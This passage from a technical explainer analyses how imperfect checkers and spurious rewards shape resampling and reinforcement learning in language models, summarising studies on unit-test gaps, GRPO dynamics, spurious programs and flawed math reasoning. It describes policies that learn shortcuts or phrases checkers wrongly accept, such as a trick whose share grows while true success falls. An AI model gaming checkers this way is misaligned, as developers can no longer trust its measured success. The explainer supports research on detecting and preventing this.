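Real checkers can make both kinds of error. Suppose a checker always accepts 10% of a policy's wrong outputs and accepts each of the others at random about 11% of the time, so f is again 0.2. Repeated selection gradually removes the wrong outputs that are accepted only by chance, and true success approaches 53%. The long-run ceiling depends only on the persistent part of f. A test suite or an answer key normally gives the same output the same verdict every time, so almost all of its errors are persistent.

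Repeated selection can also do harm if the checker accepts some wrong outputs more reliably than correct ones. Suppose a judging model accepts correct answers 90% of the time, wrong answers containing a certain confident phrase every time, and other wrong answers 10% of the time. The policy starts with 10% correct answers and 1% wrong answers that contain the phrase. True success rises to 48%, 81% and 87% over the first three rounds, as selection removes most of the ordinary wrong answers. It then declines, because each round also removes a tenth of the correct answers but none of the wrong answers with the phrase. True success falls below one half by round 22 and to 5% by round 50. Measured success rises throughout, from 90% after the third round to more than 99%, so a developer could not tell from the reward that the policy was best after three rounds.

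### When true successes are rare

The ceiling assumes unlimited attempts. With a limited number, a policy may never produce a correct one. Suppose that p is one in a million, f is one in a thousand and t is 1. In 100,000 attempts, the developer should expect about 100 spurious rewards and 0.1 true ones. The chance of even one correct attempt is about 9.5%, so in about nine runs out of ten, reward reinforces only wrong attempts.

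With unlimited attempts, one round would raise true success from one in a million to about one in a thousand. If the errors were random, a second round would raise it to 50% and a third to 99.9%. But with only 100,000 attempts, the first round will most likely produce no correct output. Perfect imitation then gives the correct output a probability of zero, so no later round can select it. Actual fine-tuning seldom reduces a probability all the way to zero, but there is no reason to expect it to raise the probability of an output that never appeared among the rewarded attempts.

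About three million attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one true success. They would also produce around 3,000 spurious ones, so a larger budget makes a correct attempt more likely but no easier to recognize, which a more accurate checker would. One round of selection can multiply an output's probability by at most 1/S. With f = 0, S is one in a million, and a single correct attempt would be enough to teach the policy the answer. With f at one in a thousand, spurious rewards raise S about a thousandfold and reduce the maximum gain by the same factor.

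Long tasks combine a low p with a moderate f. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, where the policy got 90% of steps right and the checker accepted 2% of wrong attempts, the ceiling on true success is about 0.13%.

### The ceiling in experiments on resampling

Selection can also happen without training, when people use a model. In *resampling*, the model produces answers until one passes the checker, and the user receives that answer. This draws from the same distribution as perfect imitation of rewarded attempts, so accuracy on each task equals the precision on that task. Because resampling is a single round of selection, the ceiling applies even to random errors, as long as the checker evaluates each answer only once.

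Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) seem to have been the first to demonstrate this ceiling empirically, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python programming tasks whose original tests miss many bugs. They used the original tests as the checker and treated a program as correct if it passed all the tests in HumanEval+ or MBPP+, extended versions that add many tests. For each task and model, they used at least 200 attempts on HumanEval, with 1,000 for one weak model that rarely passed, and at least 50 on MBPP.

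Weaker models had lower precision on both benchmarks. For some of them, the gap was so large that unlimited resampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model compared. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Further attempts with the same mistake would also pass, so the error is persistent.

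Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision, while f is the share of wrong programs that pass. A lower p reduces precision even if f is the same for every model. At f = 0.25, precision is 97% for a policy with p = 0.9 and 63% for one with p = 0.3. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that pass because of gaps in the tests. That may be true, but lower precision alone doesn't show it. Zhou and colleagues found that when language models did the checking, f rose with the strength of the model being checked, which is compatible with weaker models having lower precision.

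The experiment also penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, with the penalty set between 0 and 8 points. A correct program earned 1 point, and finding no passing program within K attempts earned nothing. The best K was often below 10, even though attempts themselves carried no penalty. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best K was at most 5 for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With larger penalties, it could be better to make no attempts.

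Each attempt at a task is as good as the last, but extra attempts hurt because they go mostly to hard tasks, where passing programs are more often wrong. The language model has already solved the easy tasks in its first few attempts. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model based on the results of Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of the tasks are easy (p = 0.87), 42% are hard (p = 0.13), and the checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

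On the first attempt, about 84% of passing programs are correct. If the checker rejects that attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and a second attempt that passes is correct 58% of the time. After two rejections, a third attempt that passes is correct 42% of the time. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy is therefore to stop after two attempts.

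The ceiling has to be calculated task by task, as the same numbers show. Precision is 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones, so unlimited resampling would reach an average accuracy of about 72%, compared with 100% under a perfect checker. Measuring precision over all the passing programs from one attempt per task would give 84%. That would overestimate the ceiling because the easy tasks contribute more of those programs, while the finished system has to answer the hard tasks as well.

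The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also used tests written by people, whereas a deployed system would often need to generate its own. They suggested that the same bottleneck affects models trained on selected attempts, but didn't test this. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable, on measures such as naming and comments, so a model that imitated them might learn poor style along with the bugs.

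### Stricter selection

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer chooses the score an attempt needs to pass. Raising this threshold lowers both t and f. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), a standard description of how well a score separates two groups. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given question, the accuracy of resampling depends only on p and this curve. At any threshold, selection multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by t/f.

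Youden's index, t − f, can therefore be a bad guide for choosing a threshold. For the policy with p = 0.1, a checker with t = 1 and f = 0.2 has an index of 0.8 and a ceiling of 36%. If a stricter threshold rejects half the correct attempts and all but 0.5% of the wrong ones, the index falls to about 0.5, but t/f rises from 5 to 100 and the ceiling rises to 92%. However, the policy then needs about 18 attempts for each one that passes, instead of 3.6, since the expected number is 1/S.

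The highest scores determine how far a stricter threshold can raise accuracy. If some scores go only to correct attempts, a strict enough threshold brings accuracy to 100%. If wrong attempts also receive the highest scores, t/f levels off, and so does accuracy. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy has the same limit under *best-of-N*, a method that makes N attempts and returns the one with the highest score, as N grows. If a higher score always means better odds of being correct, best-of-N never gets worse with more attempts, though resampling does at least as well for the same average number of attempts. More attempts can reduce accuracy only if attempts with some high scores are less likely to be correct than attempts with lower scores, as with the judge that always accepted the confident phrase.

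Early progress is weak evidence of where the limit lies. Accuracy depends on how the checker scores the worst attempts when the threshold is low and the best attempts when it is high, and a checker can judge one group accurately and the other poorly. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to a given number of attempts are normally compatible with both perfect accuracy later and no further improvement.

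Dorner and colleagues tested the theory by using language models from the Qwen3 and Llama families both to answer mathematics questions and to score the answers. For a small set of questions, they drew 1,000 answers to each and predicted accuracy closely from the measured ROC curves. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, best-of-N accuracy was nearly the same for different checkers up to three attempts and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter checker did as well as a 32-billion-parameter one with few attempts but fell behind with more. Because penalized reinforcement learning approaches the same distribution as resampling, they suggest that the limit may also apply to trained models, though their experiments didn't train any.

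Other work on resampling supports this general account. *T1* (2025) proves that, for a toy policy that is right half the time, rejecting more wrong answers improves best-of-N for any N of 2 or more. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also uses the policy's *coverage*, roughly how well its outputs include the good answers, to calculate how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one. Coverage matters because selection can only change the proportions of outputs that the policy already produces.

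*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses artificial checkers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. This makes it possible to study selection separately from the quality of the attempts. If these checkers accepted every correct program, the ceilings for a policy with p = 0.1 would be about 13%, 18% and 31%, so most of the rewarded programs would be wrong even with the strictest checker.

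### Where the ceiling fails

The ceiling applies to each prompt separately, on the assumption that the policy can change its behaviour on one prompt without affecting the others. Mroueh makes this assumption explicitly by optimizing over all possible policies instead of over a particular model's parameters. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one question affects its answers to others. This can raise true success above the ceiling or leave it far below, depending on which methods earn reward across the training set.

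The medal question illustrates how sharing can help. Suppose a policy looks at silver medals in 10% of its attempts and at gold in the other 90%, and that the same nation leads in both on one table in five. On those tables, both programs always earn reward, so selection can't favor the silver one. On the rest, only the silver program earns reward. A policy that learned each table separately would still choose silver in only 10% of attempts on the tables where the two agree, but would choose it in every attempt on the others, for an average of 82%.

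Now suppose the policy can learn only how often to use each method, with the same frequency on every table. The silver program earns reward on all tables and the gold program on a fifth of them, so each round of selection multiplies the odds of silver by five. The policy chooses silver 36% of the time after one round, 74% after two and 93% after three. Eventually it chooses silver almost always, including on the tables where gold would have earned the same reward. The errors on each table are persistent, but they affect the shared method much as random errors would. Learning is slower at first than if the policy learned each table separately, but it is not capped at 82%.

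Sharing across prompts can also favour a trick that works on every prompt. Suppose a policy genuinely attempts the task 99% of the time and succeeds in 30% of those attempts, and the other 1% of the time it uses a trick that the checker always accepts. On a single prompt, selection could keep the correct answers, and true success could reach at most 97%. If the policy can't carry those answers over to other prompts and learns only how often to use each approach, the trick becomes more common because it earns reward more than three times as often. Over five rounds, its share grows from 1% to 3%, 10%, 27%, 55% and 81%. Measured success rises from 31% to 86%, while true success falls from 30% to 6%.

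Both policies are extreme cases, since a real model learns some answers specific to a prompt and some general methods. The arithmetic suggests that for a single prompt, a developer should compare how often the policy already produces correct outputs with how often it produces wrong ones that pass. Across a training set, the developer should also check whether the intended method earns reward on more prompts than any shortcut the model can learn.

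## What gradient training does with spurious success

When a developer selects rewarded attempts, wrong outputs that pass the checker keep their initial share of the rewards. Reinforcement learning instead takes many small gradient steps, which can raise or lower that share. Unless otherwise noted, the calculations below apply whether the designer requires only a correct result or also a correct route to it.

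### Why common outputs gain on rare ones

In the simplest model of a policy, each possible output y to a question has its own adjustable score, θ(y). A *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^θ(y) by the sum of the same quantity over all outputs. If r(y) is 1 for outputs that the checker rewards and 0 for the rest, measured success S is the sum of π(y)r(y). Its derivative with respect to one score is

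∂S/∂θ(y) = π(y)(r(y) − S)

Gradient training changes each score in proportion to this derivative. The factor r(y) − S is the output's reward minus the average reward. The factor π(y) appears because the policy learns only from outputs it produces, so common outputs get more updates.

For two rewarded outputs a and b, the log of their probability ratio is θ(a) − θ(b), and it changes at the rate

(π(a) − π(b))(1 − S)

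This is positive whenever a is more common than b, so the more common output gains on the rarer one, even if the common one is wrong and the rare one is correct.

Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a question. It gives the correct one 10% of the time, a wrong one that passes the checker 20% of the time, and a wrong one that fails 70% of the time. Solving the equations gives the following course of training, with time shown relative to how long the policy takes to reach 90% measured success.

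| Measured success | Correct output | Wrong output that passes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 14.5% | 35.5% | 0.2 |
| 75% | 17.1% | 57.9% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 14.9% | 75.1% | 1 |
| 99% | 6.5% | 92.5% | 6 |
| 99.9% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 52 |

True success rises at first, because both rewarded outputs take probability from the unrewarded one. It peaks at about 17% and then falls, while measured success keeps rising. A policy that perfectly imitated the rewarded attempts would have reached 33% true success.

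The factor 1 − S slows the competition between rewarded outputs as measured success approaches 1. In a run of ordinary length, the competition would appear to have stopped, and a developer who ended training at 90% measured success would keep most of the correct outputs. But in this model it never quite stops, and with unlimited time the more common output ends up with all the probability.

If the correct output had started at 20% and the wrong one at 10%, the two columns would swap. True success would be 92.5% when measured success reached 99%, above the 67% that selection could achieve. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards changes the training times but not the percentages.

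This effect comes from how gradient steps act on scores, and other kinds of update don't produce it. If each step instead maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy, the ratio between the probabilities of two rewarded outputs stays the same.

A language model has no separate score for each output, so making one answer more likely also affects similar answers. Suppose the policy writes the correct solution in two phrasings, with probability 6% each, and a wrong solution that also passes, with probability 10%. Training favors the wrong solution if it reinforces each phrasing separately, but favors the correct one if the phrasings rise and fall together, because their combined probability is 12%. The softmax model can't show which case better describes a real network. *From Language to Programs* proposed a remedy for such uneven updates in 2017.

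A penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits the takeover, because the best policy under such a penalty keeps the starting ratio between rewarded outputs, as the previous section showed. In the three-output example, training for long enough with any positive penalty would therefore end with a third of the rewarded attempts correct, though this could take very long if the penalty is weak.

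### Errors that depend only on correctness

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies the softmax model to a checker with random errors, where a correct output earns an average reward of t and a wrong one earns f. The paper uses p for the probability of a bad output, which is 1 − p in the notation used here.

Under GRPO, the average advantage of a correct attempt is (t − S)/σ, where σ = √(S(1 − S)) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Substituting S = pt + (1 − p)f turns this into (1 − p)J/σ. The same steps give −pJ/σ for a wrong attempt, so the gap between the two is J/σ. With one correct output and one wrong one, the true-path probability changes at the rate

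dp/dt = η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²

apart from a constant factor, where η is the learning rate. Only J can be negative on the right-hand side, so its sign determines the direction of training:

- If J is positive, p rises towards 1.
- If J is zero, p has no systematic trend, though it drifts at random because each group contains only a few attempts.
- If J is negative, p falls towards 0, and the policy unlearns the task.

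The result also holds for many outputs. The log ratio of a correct output c to a wrong output w changes at the rate J[π(c)(1 − p) + π(w)p]/σ. When J is positive, every correct output always becomes more probable relative to every wrong one, even if the wrong one is far more common. Among the correct outputs, the one that starts out most common eventually displaces the rest.

Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, random errors affect how fast a policy learns but not how good it eventually becomes. A checker that accepts 70% of wrong programs would then eventually produce as good a policy as a perfect checker.

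The one exception is that if p starts at zero, it stays there. A softmax never assigns exactly zero probability, but the factor p² makes progress very slow when p is small. With a perfect checker, p rises about 127 times as fast at 50% as at 1%, by the formula.

### How much random errors slow learning

As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues say that a checker with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. Their own equation supports this only for tasks of medium difficulty. Compared with a perfect checker at the same p, the speed of learning is

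J√(p(1 − p)) / √(S(1 − S))

With t = 0.75 and f = 0.25, this is 50% when p is 50% but only about 11% when p is 1%. Even a checker with J close to 1 can make learning much slower on hard tasks. In the earlier example with p = 0.1%, f = 1% and t = 1, J is 0.99, but learning runs at 30% of full speed. Learning slows because spurious rewards shrink the large advantage that GRPO gives to rare successes.

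The slowdown grows as the task gets harder. With a perfect checker, a policy that succeeds once in a million attempts takes about 32 times as long to take off as one that succeeds once in a thousand. With f at 1%, that ratio rises to more than 900. A difference that large could determine whether a real training run ever learns the task.

Rejecting correct attempts mainly affects the end of training. Rad and colleagues show that the remaining failure rate falls in proportion to the square of training time if t is 1, but only in proportion to training time if t is lower. With a lower t, reducing the failure rate a hundredfold takes a hundred times as long instead of ten times.

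A penalty for moving away from the starting policy makes random errors affect the final result too. Training then settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty's. Rad and colleagues prove that p ends above its starting value if J is positive, at that value if J is zero, and below it if J is negative.

For instance, a policy might start at p = 20% and settle at 63% with a perfect checker. Under the same penalty, a checker with t = 0.75 and f = 0.25 would leave it at about 40%, and more training would not help. So the penalty that protects correct outputs against persistent errors also makes the harm from random errors permanent.

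### The experiments with Python programs

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used GRPO with groups of eight attempts and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and they then flipped some of the results at random to produce chosen values of t and f. Each run lasted 1,410 gradient steps on 10,239 problems, and they repeated every setting five times. The table gives average accuracy on 594 separate problems. The model scored about 12.8% on these before training.

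| J | t | f | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes near J = 0, as predicted. But every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy and clean training lead to the same result. Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would do.

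Of the two checkers with J = 0.3, the one that accepted wrong programs did worse. Rad and colleagues relate this to their result on the end of training, but that result predicts faster final progress when the checker never rejects a correct program, which is the opposite of what happened. The speed at the start of training explains the difference better. At p = 12.8%, the formula gives 23% of full speed for the checker that accepted wrong programs and 52% for the one that rejected correct ones. The fit is rough, because the formula also gives 52% for the checker with J = 0.7, and that run gained 5.8 points, compared with 3.2 for the J = 0.3 checker that rejected correct programs.

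The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the theory predicts. According to the formula, the policy should have started to unlearn the task at about 7% of the speed at which the clean run learned it, but it lost more points than the clean run gained. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written longer responses, which earned zero reward when they exceeded the length limit. If so, the reward depended on length as well as correctness, and the reward errors were no longer independent of the output, although the experiment was designed to make them independent.

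### What happens without independence

The prediction of full recovery assumes what Rad and colleagues call block symmetry, which means that every output has the same average advantage as the others in its group, correct or wrong. Persistent errors violate this assumption. In the three-output example, the wrong output that passes has the same advantage as the correct one, while the wrong output that fails has a lower one.

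At the start of that example, t is 1 and f is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so J is 0.78. From that value, the two-class model would predict steady progress to 100% true success. But as the failing output disappears, f rises because most of the remaining wrong attempts pass. When measured success reaches 90%, f is 0.88 and J is 0.12, and true success is already falling even though J is still positive.

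Measuring J repeatedly during training would therefore not be enough to predict the direction of training. Rad and colleagues say that their equation gives the direction at each moment even if t and f change over time, but this is true only if the checker treats all wrong outputs alike at that moment.

Whether training reinforces a wrong output depends on how that output's acceptance rate compares with S. If the checker accepts it at random half the time, the output has a positive advantage while S is below 50% and a negative one once S rises above 50%, so the policy may first learn it and later unlearn it. The output can remain in the policy indefinitely only if the checker accepts it at least as reliably as the correct outputs. For the same reason, repeated selection removes random errors and leaves persistent ones.

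In a direct reply to this line of work, Egashira and colleagues planted persistent errors in a checker and found that J at the start of training was a poor predictor of the outcome. Gupta and Joshi think the largest gap in the field is the lack of a comparable theory for exploitable errors. The three-output example shows that such errors can make the prediction fail, but it doesn't explain how a language model discovers them.

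Some results challenge the theory even for random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, for which J is zero. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

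Researchers disagree about the cause. The Qwen model may have seen the older problems before, or GRPO's cap on updates may amplify the kinds of reasoning the model already favours. Rad and colleagues leave that cap out of their equation because its effect vanishes for very small steps, so if the second explanation is correct, the steps in real training are too large for their approximation.

Gupta and Joshi also cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. In another study, which fixed the amount of training and penalized moving away from the starting policy, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The penalty could explain part of those losses, since it makes noise affect the final result, but the two-class model does not explain a collapse at J = 0.4.

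### GRPO raises whatever the checker rewards

Mroueh doesn't need to assume anything about the checker's errors, because his analysis concerns only measured success. In his idealized version of GRPO, the odds of earning reward after each round are

[S₀/(1 − S₀)] × e^(1/(β√(S(1 − S))))

Here S₀ is the starting success rate, S is the rate after the previous round, and β is again the strength of the penalty. The full formula also has a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so measured success stays above its starting value.

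The proof does not require rewarded outputs to be correct. Suppose a policy answers correctly half the time, and a deterministic checker accepts 20% of its correct outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. With β = 2, measured success rises from 40% to about 66%, as the theorem guarantees, but true success falls from 50% to about 39%.

Mroueh tested the analysis by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on GSM8K. Its average success rate on the 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate quickly approached 100% on some questions and fluctuated between checkpoints on others. It hardly rose on questions that the model never answered correctly before training, which agrees with the prediction that a success rate of zero stays at zero.

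The experiment used final-answer correctness as both the reward and the measure of success, so it can't show how much of the gain came from sound reasoning. The theory doesn't guarantee that the rounds converge, and they diverged in one simulation with a strong penalty and a starting success rate of 0.1%.

### When correct reasoning wins although only answers count

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, ask when training on answers also improves the reasoning behind them. They therefore use a stricter standard, counting an attempt as on the true path only if its written reasoning is accurate and complete. The acceptance rate t is then the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and f is the chance that flawed reasoning does.

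Wen and colleagues assume that t is greater than f, which they call logical coherence. With large groups, the average advantage is (1 − p)(t − f)/σ for correct reasoning and −p(t − f)/σ for flawed reasoning. Rad and colleagues later derived the same expressions for random errors. Wen and colleagues conclude that correct reasoning becomes steadily more common. They also expect t to rise and f to fall during training, which would speed up this increase.

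The assumption is plausible for most mathematics problems, though Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when a model habitually reasons badly in a way that happens to give the right answer. But the conclusion can fail even when the assumption holds. In the three-output example, t is greater than f throughout. At 90% measured success, the correct output has an average advantage of about +0.33 and the wrong outputs average about −0.06, yet the correct output is becoming less likely. The wrong outputs' average is negative even though one of them earns as much as the correct output and gets five times as many updates. Inferring a rise in p from average advantages, as the proof does, requires something like block symmetry.

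The experiments give the optimistic view more support than the theorem does. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They had a smaller language model judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Precision, the share of right answers that had correct reasoning, rose steadily throughout training. If selection had acted on each question separately, precision on each question would have stayed the same. Correct reasoning may have been the most common way to earn reward, or the model may have learned methods that worked across many questions.

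However, the evidence depends on the judge. If training made the model's solutions more like those the judge tends to approve, precision would appear to rise even if the reasoning didn't improve. Wen and colleagues judged each solution several times to reduce the effect of inconsistent verdicts, but this doesn't remove a bias that all the verdicts share.

They also compared a trained version of the model with the original by giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. When only the answer counted, the original caught up as the number of attempts grew. Guessing can have a large effect on this measure, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and blind guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. When at least one attempt had to have both a right answer and correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its advantage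 was less clear on the easier sets MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly in nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. Because almost every attempt at those questions is rewarded, the factor 1 − S is close to zero, and the reward does very little to replace flawed solutions with sound ones. On the harder questions, the share of correct answers grew faster than the share of those answers that had correct reasoning.

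## Correct answers reached by wrong routes

The theory so far has treated the share of wrong routes among rewarded attempts as known. That share is hard to measure when the final answer is right, because somebody has to read each route to check it. In this section, an attempt is on a true path only if both its route and its answer are correct.

Researchers first studied this kind of spurious success in systems that translate questions or commands into programs and learn only from the result of running them.

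### Programs that work by accident

*From Language to Programs* used SCONE, a dataset in which each example gives a starting arrangement of objects, a series of five commands and the correct final arrangement. In its Scene section, the objects are people in coloured shirts and hats. One command is to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. The correct program identifies the man by his yellow hat. A spurious program moves whoever wears a red shirt to the first position, which happens to give the same arrangement. Rewarding this program teaches the policy to interpret "the man in the yellow hat" as the person in the red shirt. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example gave the correct final arrangement, and almost all of them were spurious.

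REINFORCE, the basic method of this family, samples likely programs more often, so it may never find a correct program that the policy considers unlikely. Even if it could try every program, it would weight each rewarded one by its current probability, as derived in the previous section. If a spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, about 99% of the update goes to the spurious one. Short programs start with an advantage because a policy that chooses evenly at every step makes them much more likely than long ones, and the spurious programs that training settled on tended to be short.

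The paper's remedy, the "meritocratic" update, changes the weights. Let q(z) be program z's share of the probability that the policy gives to all the rewarded programs it has found. The update then weights z by

q(z)^β / Σ q(z′)^β

where the sum runs over the same rewarded programs. At β = 1, the weights are proportional to probability, and at β = 0 they are equal. If the policy has found one correct program and one spurious program that is 100 times as likely, the correct one gets 1% of the weight at β = 1, 24% at β = 0.25 and 50% at β = 0. Unlike in REINFORCE, the weights for each example add up to 1, so an example with only unlikely rewarded programs counts as much as any other.

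The method also searches differently. It builds many partial programs side by side and sometimes keeps one at random instead of the most likely one, so a single dominant program can't crowd out the rest. With this search, accuracy on full five-command examples depended on β as follows.

| β | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
| 0.25 | 48.9% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
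| 0 | 46.3% | 23.5% | 42.4% |

Equal weights gained nine points on Scene and lost eleven on Tangrams, so no single β is best. Equal weights help only when the policy's own preferences are worse than having none. If a search finds one correct program and 99 spurious ones, equal weighting gives the correct one only 1% of the weight. A policy that has begun to prefer correct programs would do better with weights that follow its preferences, so the paper suggests raising β towards 1 during training. Tangrams programs can refer to objects only by position, which probably leaves fewer ways to pick the right object for the wrong reason.

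The complete method, tuned for each domain, scored 46.2% on Scene, compared with 33.9% for REINFORCE. The two methods tied on Tangrams. A test example counts as correct if the final arrangement is right, so these scores can also include spurious successes.

The programs themselves give better evidence about routes. In one training example, an older method, which used ordinary search and β = 1, put 89% of its probability on a program that moved the second person to position 2 and ignored the description in the command. On new examples, a policy trained this way referred to people only by position, never by shirt or hat. The new method put only 12% on its top program, which was correct, and spread the rest over several other programs that earned reward. It learned to refer to people by position, shirt and hat.

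### Using failure on new tasks as a signal

Training can exploit the fact that spurious programs are inconsistent across examples. If many commands mention a yellow hat, the correct reading of the phrase works every time, while the accidental readings that work differ from one example to the next. Agarwal and colleagues built a method on this difference. They reasoned that a policy trained on spurious successes should do worse on unseen tasks, so a designer can judge a reward by how well the resulting policy generalizes.

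Their method, Meta Reward Learning, adds a second reward to the original one. This *auxiliary reward* applies only to attempts that already succeed. It scores them on features such as the length of a program or how many of the things named in the question it uses. The method learns the weights on those features by repeating two steps:

1. The policy takes one training step using the auxiliary reward.
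2. The method measures how well the updated policy earns the original reward on a separate validation set, and adjusts the feature weights to improve that result.

Nobody has to label attempts as spurious. However, the validation set uses the same checker, so a shortcut that also works there would survive. If the same nation led in both gold and silver in every validation table, the validation results would not favor the silver program.

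The maze experiment shows the harm most cleanly. An agent that can't see the maze receives written directions to a goal in one corner of a 7 × 7 grid with 14 deadly traps. The researchers gave every agent a fixed store of successful routes to learn from, so exploration played no part. One agent learned only from routes that followed the directions. Another learned from those routes plus some that reached the goal without following the directions. Both agents succeeded on nearly 100% of the training mazes. On 300 new mazes, the first reached the goal 92.6% of the time and the second 69.8%.

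Two policies with the same training reward differed by 23 points because of what they had imitated. The gap depends on how many spurious routes the researchers added, so it doesn't estimate the harm in ordinary training. With the auxiliary reward, the second agent reached 74.5%, closing about a fifth of the gap.

The effect was smaller on questions about tables. Accuracy on new questions rose from 42.9% to 44.1% on WikiTableQuestions and from 72.4% to 74.8% on WikiSQL. Part of the gain came from a broader search for successful programs, which the researchers also tested alone. The learned auxiliary reward accounts for 0.8 points on WikiTableQuestions and 0.6 on WikiSQL. The reward's features helped less when applied after training. Using them to re-rank a trained policy's programs lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, or raised it by 0.2 if the ranking also used the policy's own probabilities.

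The learned reward favoured shorter programs and those that matched more of the question. The preference for shorter programs is surprising because short programs were often spurious in *From Language to Programs*. Whether length is a useful or misleading clue may depend on the program language.

Later work used other clues to identify correct programs. In *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018) steered the search towards programs that share words with the question or contain a matching keyword, such as "Max" for "most". Together with a new update rule, this beat the best earlier result on a dataset of linked questions about tables by five percentage points. A 2021 method rewarded programs for translating a phrase the same way in related sentences, and a 2023 method ran the candidate programs on other inputs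 and discarded those whose results differed from the majority's.

Testing a spurious program on another input exposes it only if the program gets that input wrong. In an example from Misra and colleagues, a table lists five rugby players, and the question is which nation scored the most points. A spurious program returns the nation in the row with the lowest index number. Misra and colleagues suggest exposing it by swapping the index numbers of the first two rows, but both players are English, so the program would still return England. Swapping the index numbers of the first and third rows would work, because the third player is French.

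Even the program that the paper treats as correct may be wrong. It finds the player with the most points and returns her nation, but the question could equally mean the nation with the highest total. England leads either way, with 44 points for its best player and 114 in total, so the answer doesn't show which program is right.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

A program has a definite meaning that a person can compare with the question. A written solution to a mathematics problem is harder to judge because it mixes essential steps with incidental remarks, and because readers differ on how much it may leave out.

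*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* gave an early measurement, in 2022, of how often right answers came from faulty reasoning, using school-level problems and human annotators. The best earlier system made a reasoning error in 14.0% of its solutions with the right final answer. The paper's best system, which used a learned reward model, reduced this to 3.4%. Precision, as the term is used here, therefore rose from 86% to almost 97%.

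Correct answers come from flawed reasoning much more often on competition problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for final answers. The problems came from the preliminary round of the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and OpenMathReasoning, a public collection. Three mathematics graduate students with competition experience reviewed each solution in turn. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it.

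| Source | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Measured success was 80%, true success 40% and precision just under 50%. Every solution with sound reasoning had the right answer, so t was 1 in this sample. Of the 88 solutions with flawed reasoning, 59 still had the right answer, so f was 67%, far higher than blind guessing could produce. An olympiad solution can reach the correct answer by extending a pattern from small cases without proving it, and the annotators counted this as guessing. Guesses made up 34% of the flawed solutions and logical fallacies 60%.

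The sample is small, so the 95% margin on the overall precision is about nine points either way, and zero sound solutions out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20% on IMO problems. The annotators also knew which answers were right, because they saw the reference solution and the result of the automatic answer check. The introduction gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions that contained flaws, but in the paper's results 57.7% is the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning, so the flawed share is 42.3%.

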